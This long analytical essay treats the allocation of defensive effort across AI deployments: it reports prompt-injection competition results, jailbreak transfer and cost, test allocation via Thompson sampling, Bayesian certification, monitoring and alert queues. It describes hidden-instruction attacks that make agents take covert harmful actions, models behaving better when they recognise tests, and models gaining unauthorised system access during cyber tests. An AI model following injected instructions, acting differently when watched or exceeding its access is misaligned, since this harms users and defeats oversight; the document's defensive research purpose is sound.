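How much deployments share is an empirical question. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from nine developers. The attacks hid instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a code file. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

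The competitors succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, and the overlap between models will probably stay relevant longer than the rates.

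One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by a single competitor, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models. A person who finds one such pattern can evidently reuse it with small changes in very different products. But this group was exceptional, since the next most widespread group covered only eight scenarios and five models.

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer directly by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that could not process images. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Competitors could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

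For a red team that wants to protect many models, an attack on the strongest model is the most informative because it probably works on the others too. But it also takes the most work to find. At the competition's average rates, one success took about 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. These attackers did not face the diminishing returns in the running example, where each extra unit of defence on a deployment achieved less than the one before. However, the count includes repeated successes with similar attacks, so it does not show that competitors kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The average also does not apply to every scenario, since nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 that counted towards the main results, despite about 12,000 attempts against the model.

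The model can easily include a shared weakness that reaches only some deployments. If a common failure defeats each deployment's safeguards with probability f, the expected loss becomes L + qf(V − L). In the running example, the first shared unit is then worthwhile when qf is above 0.22. If f is about one half, as the share of scenarios might suggest, q must be above 0.43. That share counts the 21 scenarios in which at least one of 63 variants worked, so f would be lower for any single attack.

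### How few attacks break a whole group of models

Transfer rates measure how far one attack spreads, but a real attacker can use several. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore find the smallest number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models, and divide it by the number of models in the group. If the goal is to break all eight models in a group, the result is one eighth when a single attack works on all of them and one when each model needs its own.

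Finding the minimum number of attacks needed to break all the models is NP-hard, so a greedy search estimates it. The search looks for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats on the rest. The result is an upper bound, because a better attacker might need fewer attacks.

The study applied this method to open language models before and after distillation. One group had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The attacks were meant to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of different attacks needed per request.

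| Group and goal | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break all six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Break half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Break all eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Break half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The original models' weaknesses already overlapped a lot, since one or two attacks were usually enough to break half the models in either group. Distillation increased the overlap, but the two teachers had very different effects in the two groups, which makes it hard to predict how much another shared teacher would matter.

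Some of the change may arise because the student models are individually weaker. In a separate test on ten small language models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 reduced the group measure by 15.0% and the models' average individual robustness by 5.3%. A company that tested each model separately would have noticed only the 5.3% drop. A comparison with students of different teachers would show more directly how much of the damage comes from sharing a teacher.

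The attacks also used the models' internal probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see in a commercial chatbot. The study is good evidence that distillation can concentrate weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many attacks an outsider would need against today's leading products.

### Universal jailbreaks and the price of finding one

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. If a common failure means only that such a weakness exists and experts can find it, q has been close to one.

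Finding a way around safeguards has become harder, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The ratio is a rough guide to progress because it comes from one search on each of two different systems, but the result shows that safeguards can make an expert's work much harder.

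The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and it attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. This supports putting effort into safeguards that many deployments share, because newer models apparently do not become more robust by default.

The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in later tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's account, the institute found more in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so these shared fixes may have lowered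 q very little.

Broader training seems to do more. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the refusal rate in its tests of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results for 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition series. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Every customer who switches to the new model benefits from this reduction of more than two-thirds. But the attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026, and new attacks designed for Astra may succeed more often.

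q depends on how much effort an attack takes and how many people are willing to make that effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Incident records can't yet be used to estimate q either, since they cluster in a few firms for reasons that may have little to do with shared flaws.

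A universal jailbreak threatens some deployments more than others because someone has to want the forbidden answer. That is likely among the users of a public chatbot and much less likely among a hospital's own nurses. Instructions hidden in a referral letter are a bigger danger to the hospital. A developer should therefore estimate q separately for each kind of attack before deciding how much shared effort to spend on it.

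### Where one weakness stops

Models differ greatly in how much it costs to jailbreak them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of four leading models that estimated what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber misuse. The testers found no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker who can afford only the cheaper jailbreaks therefore has no shared weakness to exploit across all four models.

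Protection can also vary within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Its developers had concentrated on biological requests. The shared safeguard in the running example reduced every risk at once, but this protection left most kinds of misuse almost as easy as before. A clothing shop gains little from it, so the developer should not count the shop's full value when deciding how much the protection is worth.

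Cisco tested 15 models with attacks that continued over several messages and found success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Two deployments of the same model can also differ. In the same test, the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. A deployer may not know which setting its supplier has chosen.

Some attacks that work on one model fail on others. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but worked on none of the closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The researchers chose to release these attacks because they did not transfer to the closed models, so the set shows that such attacks exist but not how common they are. An attack often failed when the researchers tried it again, even on the model where it had first succeeded.

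### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The formula assumes that a common failure defeats all local safeguards. This is reasonable for a monitor built on the same model as the agent, since it may miss an attack for the same reason the agent followed it, but too pessimistic for permissions that ordinary software enforces. If the coding agent has no access to the customer database, no prompt can make it delete the database unless the attacker also breaks the access control.

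Suppose a unit of work on permissions halves the loss from a failure instead of the chance of one. Four units placed as before reduce the losses to 2.5, 1.5 and 2. Even if a common failure then brings down all three deployments, the total loss is 6, so the expected loss is 6 for every value of q. With ordinary local effort and shared training, the best plan at q = 0.5 left an expected loss of 10.13. Dziemian and colleagues also argue for defences of this kind, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing its actions.

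Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and it can't block actions that the agent needs for its job. Many of the harmful actions in the competition were of this kind. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read so that its owner would miss it. Removing the assistant's ability to mark messages as read would prevent this attack but make the assistant less helpful every day. Restricting permissions works best when a product has powers that it rarely uses.

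### What a second model is worth

Splitting deployments between two models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but it does not by itself reduce expected loss. Suppose q is 0.3 and the defender moves the medical assistant to an unrelated model with the same q. Each deployment still has a 30% chance of suffering a common failure, so the expected loss with four local units stays at 9.6. The chance that every deployment suffers a common failure falls from 30% to 9%, while the chance that at least one does rises from 30% to 51%.

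A second model also makes shared effort less productive. When all three deployments used one model, moving one unit to shared training reduced the expected loss to 9.08. With two models, that unit can improve only one of them. Even if the defender spends it on the medical assistant's model, where it helps most, the expected loss is 9.53. Someone also has to test and maintain both models.

The drawbacks of using a second model are greater still if it is weaker. If a firm had split its work evenly between two models in FAR.AI's test, one that resisted the attacks and one that was broken for under $300, it would have made half of its products much easier to attack. If the second model was distilled from the first, the firm may accept these drawbacks and gain little independence.

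Using different models is worth paying for when losing everything at once is much worse than losing the same amount in stages. A hospital whose two triage assistants run on different models can keep admitting patients if one model fails. A defender who cares about this should put a separate value on total failure. For most other deployers, choosing the most robust model available and limiting its permissions looks like a better use of money than buying a second model.

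### Copies that a shared fix cannot reach

When a developer fixes a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers, every customer gets the fix. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute's report points out that the developer can't repair weaknesses in downloaded copies. Users can also switch off added monitoring and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

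The case for shared effort after release is weaker when fixes may not reach every deployment. If a fix has only a one-half probability of reaching each deployment in the running example, the break-even value of q rises from 0.22 to 0.36. If it reaches none, the shared unit of effort is wasted. Developers therefore have to build any protection into the weights before release. The institute reports early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can help, though it is unclear how well this works in practice.

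A company that runs a downloaded model honestly can partly make up for missing shared fixes by adding local safeguards and planning a switch to newer versions. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it doesn't want safeguards, so neither shared fixes nor local reviewers reach that deployment. A defender should exclude it when estimating how much value either measure would protect.

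## Testing on a budget when failure rates are unknown

The models so far take failure rates as given, but a developer usually has to estimate them by testing. Suppose ten tests of the coding agent have produced four failures, while nobody has tested the medical assistant. More tests of the coding agent will almost certainly find more failures, while tests of the medical assistant may find nothing or reveal a much worse problem.

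Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A tester who always picks the deployment with the highest observed failure rate can overlook one that fails often. If the medical assistant fails 40% of the time, it still has a 60% chance of passing its first test. If it passes, the tester would estimate its failure rate at zero and might never test it again.

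### Thompson sampling by hand

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933, handles this conflict by adding randomness where the tester knows little. The tester describes their belief about each deployment's failure rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every rate as equally likely. Each failure adds 1 to the first number and each pass adds 1 to the second. The average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). The tester then repeats four steps:

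1. Draw a random failure rate for each deployment from its Beta distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the loss from a failure.
3. Test the deployment with the largest product.
4. Update that deployment's distribution with the result.

The table shows three rounds for the running example, with made-up draws and test results. All three deployments start at Beta(1, 1).

| Round | Medical assistant (loss 10) | Coding agent (loss 6) | Shopping chatbot (loss 2) | Result |
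|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.70 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 | Coding agent fails |
| 2 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 0.60 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 | Medical assistant passes |
| 3 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 | 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 | Coding agent passes |

After the first round, the coding agent's distribution is Beta(2, 1), with an average failure rate of 0.67. The second round changes the medical assistant's distribution to Beta(1, 2), with an average of 0.33. The third changes the coding agent's distribution to Beta(2, 2), and its average falls to 0.5.

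Before any tests, the method has a 69% chance of choosing the medical assistant, 29% for the coding agent and 2% for the chatbot. After these three rounds, the chances are about 50% for the medical assistant, 48% for the coding agent and below 3% for the chatbot. The method could still choose the medical assistant after a single pass because Beta(1, 2) is wide and often produces high draws. After a hundred passes, nearly all the draws would be close to zero, and the method would test the other systems instead.

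### A trial on recorded airline tasks

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tried this on an AI agent that handles bookings, cancellations and flight changes for an airline. The data covered 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 recorded trials of each and 824 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. Each scenario had a fixed impact score: 5 if it called for an irreversible action, 4 for a change involving payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change and 1 for looking something up.

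The researchers then replayed the records. Whenever a testing policy chose a scenario, it received that scenario's next recorded result, in an order shuffled in advance. They repeated this with 30 shuffles, using the same ones for every policy. A policy's score was the total impact of the failures it found, as a percentage of what an oracle could find by picking the worst recorded failures with hindsight.

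| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

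With 50 trials, the full method found about 3.5 times as much as uniform testing. A simple rule that multiplies impact by the observed failure rate found 82% as much as the full method. The rule treats untested scenarios as certain to fail and picks a scenario at random one time in ten. Most of the gain therefore comes from following up on failures and weighting them by impact, which a small developer could do in a spreadsheet. Thompson sampling without the scenario features did no better than this rule at 50 trials but was clearly ahead at 300. By then it was exploring less because its estimates had improved, while the simple rule still chose a tenth of its tests at random.

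The features are facts known before testing, such as whether a task involves a payment. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict each scenario's failure rate, and the prediction counts as two extra trials. For example, a predicted rate of 0.8 adds 1.6 to the first Beta number and 0.4 to the second. Adding these predictions helped only at 50 and 100 trials, when most scenarios had few results of their own. A developer is in a similar position when a new customer launches a product much like an existing one.

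The advantage over uniform testing shrinks to about 1.2 times at 700 trials, because by then any policy has used most of the 824 records. This happens partly because each recorded failure can turn up only once in the replay. A live system can fail in the same way every day, so uniform testing would not catch up like this. But if the developer repaired each flaw, the advantage would shrink as the flaws ran out.

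The score also counts repeated failures of the same scenario. The oracle's 50 trials are all failures with an impact of 5, and they could come from only a few scenarios. If the developer repairs a flaw after its first failure, finding it nine more times adds little, so the 86% probably overstates how many separate problems the method would find.

Failures were also common in this experiment. The paper's cost figures imply that about 43% of the trials under uniform testing ended in failure. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures in 50 tests, and the method would have almost no information to use. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and airline tasks may not resemble medical or coding ones.

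The researchers set the impact scores by hand, and a mistake in them would misdirect every later test. For instance, a lookup scores 1 even if the agent reveals another passenger's booking. The simulated customers also did not include attackers. An attacker can keep choosing the one kind of request that works, so a low failure rate among ordinary customers offers little protection.

### How many clean tests a rare harm requires

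Testers looking for rare, severe harms will usually see no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs works out how much such a clean result should change a developer's mind. The argument uses only elementary probability, so readers can check it themselves.

Suppose the system has one of two harm rates. It either causes harm in a share p of conversations, which would be unacceptable, or in a smaller share rp, which would be acceptable. Here r is a number between 0 and 1, so r = 0.5 means that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n for the unacceptable system and (1 − rp)^n for the acceptable one. The ratio of these two chances is

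[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by this ratio. Let t be the ratio the tester wants to reach. With t = 0.1, even odds become odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance that the system is unacceptable. Setting the ratio equal to t and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(t) / [ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − rp)].

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − rp) is close to −rp, so

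n ≈ −ln(t) / (p(1 − r)).

With t = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the numerator of this fraction is 2.303. If the harm rate is 1 in 100, the tester needs 2.303/0.005, or about 461 clean tests (458 without the approximation). If it is 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 460,500.

The threshold t should also be stricter for severe harms. Kaur derives t from how bad it would be to release an unacceptable system compared with delaying an acceptable one. If releasing the unacceptable system is 100 times as bad, and the system is initially equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, t should be 0.01. This doubles the requirement to 915 clean tests for the common harm and about 921,000 for the rare one.

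AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of passing all of 520 independent tests, but a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance. With a million conversations a day, the second system would still cause harm about ten times a day. At 95% confidence, 520 clean tests rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 174.

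For common harms, however, finding no harmful answers is strong evidence that a system is acceptable. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, even one harmful answer in 520 tests would be evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unacceptable system would produce about five on average and an acceptable one between two and three. Kaur concludes that current public test sets are large enough to certify systems against harms this common but far too small for the rarest harms.

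### When a sharper test beats a larger one

A tester can also get more evidence from each test. Suppose a red-team campaign finds harm with probability q₁ if the system is unacceptable and q₀ if it is acceptable. A campaign that finds no harm multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable systems (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀ = 0.1), so a single clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unacceptable by nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 440,000 clean tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, five clean campaigns would provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 0.1.

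A high success rate can be a poor reason to choose a red team. The UK AI Security Institute's testers jailbroke every system they tested, so their success rate is little help in judging which safeguards are stronger. The time they needed is more useful for this because it differed greatly between models.

Kaur's probabilities are invented to show how the formula works. To measure q₁, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

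These calculations assume that tests are independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, and counting it as a hundred tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Even fixed prompts are often variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a group, 520 of them provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

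Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare harm by breaking it into more likely steps and estimating each one separately. If a harm happens only after five events, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 1 in 100,000. By a standard rule given in *SCARCE* (2026), plain testing would need about 10 million samples to estimate this rate, while using 1,000 samples for each step would take only 5,000. Earlier versions of this approach needed an expert to define how close an outcome was to failure, and *SCARCE* proposes learning this from data. The estimate will be too low if the harm can also happen without going through these steps.

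### When the model recognises a test

Running more tests can't correct for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Within each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

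The tests that developers actually use can be much easier to tell apart from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of this.

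Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports experiments that altered several models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This significantly affected how safely they behaved, but the effect differed between models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

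Suppose a model causes harm in 1 in 100 real conversations but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its harm rate under test is then 1 in 10,000, so the tester would need about 46,000 clean tests instead of the earlier 458. The tester could not tell this from the clean results alone.

More realistic tests help reduce test awareness. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Realistic tests are easier to build for chatbots than for agents, whose tests also need realistic files, tools and network connections.

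### Matching the schedule to the goal

Suppose the developer has run ten tests on each of the three deployments. The medical assistant passed all ten, the coding agent failed all ten and the chatbot failed five. The best place for the next test depends on why the developer is testing:

- To find costly failures, Thompson sampling would almost certainly choose the coding agent.
- To estimate each failure rate precisely, the developer should test the chatbot, whose rate is the most uncertain.
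- To certify the medical assistant against a harm rate of 1 in 100, the developer should continue testing it until it has passed 458 times in a row.

A developer looking for failures also has to decide when to stop. Waiting until the red team finds nothing more may take too long, since successful attacks in the prompt injection competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts.

Failures found this way are a misleading measure of how often the system fails. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's cost figures imply that about 87% of the 50 trials chosen by the full method in their replay ended in failure, twice the rate under uniform testing. A regulator who compared two developers by their red-team failure rates might penalise the one that searched better.

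In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to estimate precisely how many prompts in a set a model would handle reliably, for example at least 90% of the time. They chose each test to reduce the uncertainty in that number as much as possible. On two sets of tasks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer tests than going through the prompts in order. The method saved almost no tests on a set of harmful requests with a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all of them and confirming such a high rate took many tests per request. They found that always choosing the test with the largest expected benefit worked slightly better than Thompson sampling.

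Running each prompt only once can be very misleading. In one study, an agent answered 17 of 27 research questions correctly in a single run, but repeated runs suggested it could answer only about six of them correctly more than 90% of the time.

To estimate failure rates in actual use, the developer needs a representative sample of that use. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for OpenAI's models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. In their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, they predicted that a behaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but it occurred 35.2 times. Even a representative sample is unlikely to contain the rarest failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

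Certification also has to allow for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions.

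Having a person read every session would take a lot of reviewer time. One version of the method used an imperfect automatic judge to label most sessions and obtained accurate labels for only a random sample. It needed 8,943 sessions but only 896 accurate labels, which suits a developer with plenty of computing power and few reviewers. But the limit treats all new failures alike, and the researchers acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from an extremely unlikely event if that harm could be unlimited.

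Their method also lets a developer combine certification with a search for failures. If a fifth of the tests are random draws from ordinary use, the developer can direct the rest at whatever looks most dangerous. The calculation gives less weight to tasks tested more often than they occur in use, and more weight to those tested less often, up to five times the normal weight. The developer has to know how the two frequencies compare, and may need more tests to get the limit low enough because the weights are uneven.

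The allocation of protective effort should account for these uncertainties. The medical assistant passed all ten of its tests, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. At a loss of 10 per failure, its expected loss could be as high as 2.6, compared with about 1 for the chatbot that failed half its tests. Entering the medical assistant's failure rate as zero would give it no protective effort. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe, and a lack of reported incidents is weak reassurance because incident records have gaps.

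A developer with 11,900 large customers can't run hundreds of tests on each of their deployments. It could instead test a random sample from each type of product and use the average failure rate for that type as the starting estimate for the untested deployments. A deployment with unusual tools or permissions should get its own tests, because its failure rate may be far from the average.

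## Monitoring and incident response held in reserve

Testing gives a defender a rough idea of where failures are likely, but it does not show which deployment will fail next. The defender can therefore hold some effort in reserve, monitor the deployments and decide later where to use it.

### Acting in stages

In the static version of weapon-target assignment, the defender assigns all weapons at once. *Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Günsel, 2008) describes a dynamic version with several stages, in which the defender uses some weapons, assesses the result and then plans the next stage. Hosein and Athans also studied this version.

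In the running example, suppose each unit of effort is one repair attempt with an even chance of completely removing a deployment's flaw. The greedy plan of 2, 2, 0 leaves an expected loss of 6, partly because it gives the medical assistant a second unit even if the first has already fixed it. A defender who checks after every unit can always work on the most valuable deployment that is still broken. Four attempts produce no repairs with probability 1/16, one with 4/16, two with 6/16 and three or more with 5/16. These outcomes leave losses of 18, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected loss is 3.875.

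A defender who checks only once, after two units, has an expected loss of 4.625 and gets about 65% of the benefit of checking every time, which matters if checks take a lot of effort. The checks also have to be accurate, because a careless retest will lead the defender to leave a deployment that is still broken.

### Waiting for the incident

Now suppose that exactly one of the three deployments, chosen at random, will have an incident. If the defender commits four units in advance, split 2, 2 and 0, the expected loss is 6/3 = 2. If the defender holds all four back and sends them to the incident, the loss is 0.625, 0.375 or 0.125, depending on which deployment is hit, and the average is 0.375.

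This comparison assumes that response works as well as prevention, so that each unit halves the loss even though the incident has begun. It also assumes that the defender always notices. If monitoring misses an incident with probability m, nobody uses the reserve in those cases and the average loss is 6. The expected loss is then

0.375(1 − m) + 6m = 0.375 + 5.625m,

which is below 2 only while m is below about 0.29.

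Responding late has the same effect as missing some incidents. With perfect detection, the reserve is better only if less than 29% of the harm happens before the responders start work. The two problems add up, so a monitor that misses 10% of incidents, with responders who arrive after 20% of the harm, brings the reserve close to the break-even point. Weak responses matter less because all four units go to one place. If each unit removed only a quarter of the remaining loss instead of half, the reserve would still reduce the loss to 1.90.

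The defender can also hold only part of the effort in reserve. The table gives the expected loss for each split, assuming that units placed in advance still work when monitoring misses the incident.

| Held back | Placed in advance | m = 0 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0.38 | 0.94 | 2.06 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 1 medical | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 1 medical, 1 coding | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 2.08 |
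| 1 | 2 medical, 1 coding | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 2 medical, 2 coding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A mixed plan is best for most values of m. Even a poor monitor justifies holding back at least one unit, as long as it misses fewer than 60% of incidents.

The reserve helps less when incidents coincide. If two of the three deployments fail at once, holding a reserve leaves an average loss of 2.67, compared with 4 for the plan made in advance. If all three fail, perhaps from a common cause, the defender has to split the reserve 2, 2, 0, and both plans leave a loss of 6.

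Unlike an unfired interceptor missile, a responder's idle time can't be saved for the next stage. A developer can avoid most of this waste by giving responders work they can drop at once, such as red-teaming.

### Screening first, reviewing second

Effort held in reserve for incidents is useful only if someone notices them, and nobody can read everything a popular model writes. Developers therefore run a quick scan over the records and review only what it flags. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search that year for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic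 already knew about and no others as severe.

An earlier, much narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. One of those tests contained an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only after identifying the missing transcripts in August. The rate m therefore has to include incidents in records that are never screened.

The screen's alert threshold should depend on how much the reviewers can read. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and the reviewers can read 500. A sensitive screen flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 1% of the rest, for about 10,100 alerts. The reviewers read a random 5% of these and find four or five harmful ones. A stricter screen flags 60 of the harmful conversations and 0.04% of the rest, for about 460 alerts. The reviewers can read all of these, so they find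 all 60.

Alerts that are very likely to be real should skip review. If a review takes one hour and a response takes ten, reviewing an alert first takes 1 + 10p hours on average, where p is the chance that the alert is real. Responding at once takes ten hours, so review saves time only when p is below 90%. This threshold is one minus the ratio of review time to response time. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) dérives the best use of costly checks under a budget and finds the same threshold, with costs in place of times. The checks go to cases whose probability lies within an interval, and the lower end of that interval falls as the budget grows.

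Running more copies of the same monitor helps less than adding independent monitors, because the copies make the same mistakes. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), averaging the results of N monitors whose errors have correlation r multiplies the variance of the error by (1 − r)/N + r. With r = 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of its original value, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 30%. Ten independent monitors would reduce it to 10%.

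### How delay grows near full capacity

Alerts arrive unevenly, so they queue even when reviewers have enough time on average. In the simplest standard model, alerts arrive at random, averaging λ an hour, and a single reviewer handles an average of μ an hour, with review times that also vary at random. The average time from an alert to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) hours. In the table, the reviewer can handle ten alerts an hour.

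| Alerts per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

When reviewers are busy 99% of the time, the average alert waits most of a working day or longer, though their manager may think the team is efficient. Cutting false alarms is especially valuable near full capacity. With 9.5 alerts an hour, removing one in ten reduces the average time to clear an alert from two hours to about 41 minutes.

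Sharing reviewers across products also shortens response times. When two reviewers each handle nine alerts an hour from their own product, an alert takes an average of an hour to resolve, including the wait. If they share one queue, the average falls to about 32 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if each reviewer can judge alerts from either product.

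A sudden wave of alerts takes a long time to clear when reviewers are already near capacity. A reviewer who can handle ten alerts an hour and usually receives nine can reduce a backlog by only one alert an hour. If a weakness shared by many products adds 100 alerts at once, clearing the backlog takes about 100 working hours.

### Why a predictable order is easy to exploit

When a team gets more alerts than it can review, always reading the most serious kind first lets an attacker who knows the order hide among the alerts nobody reaches. Suppose a reviewer can read ten alerts a day, and the medical assistant and the coding agent each raise ten, nearly all of them false. A reviewer who always starts with the medical alerts never gets to the coding ones. If the reviewer instead uses the random split from the security game, reading on average 62.5% of the medical alerts and 37.5% of the coding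 alerts, the expected loss is again at most 3.75.

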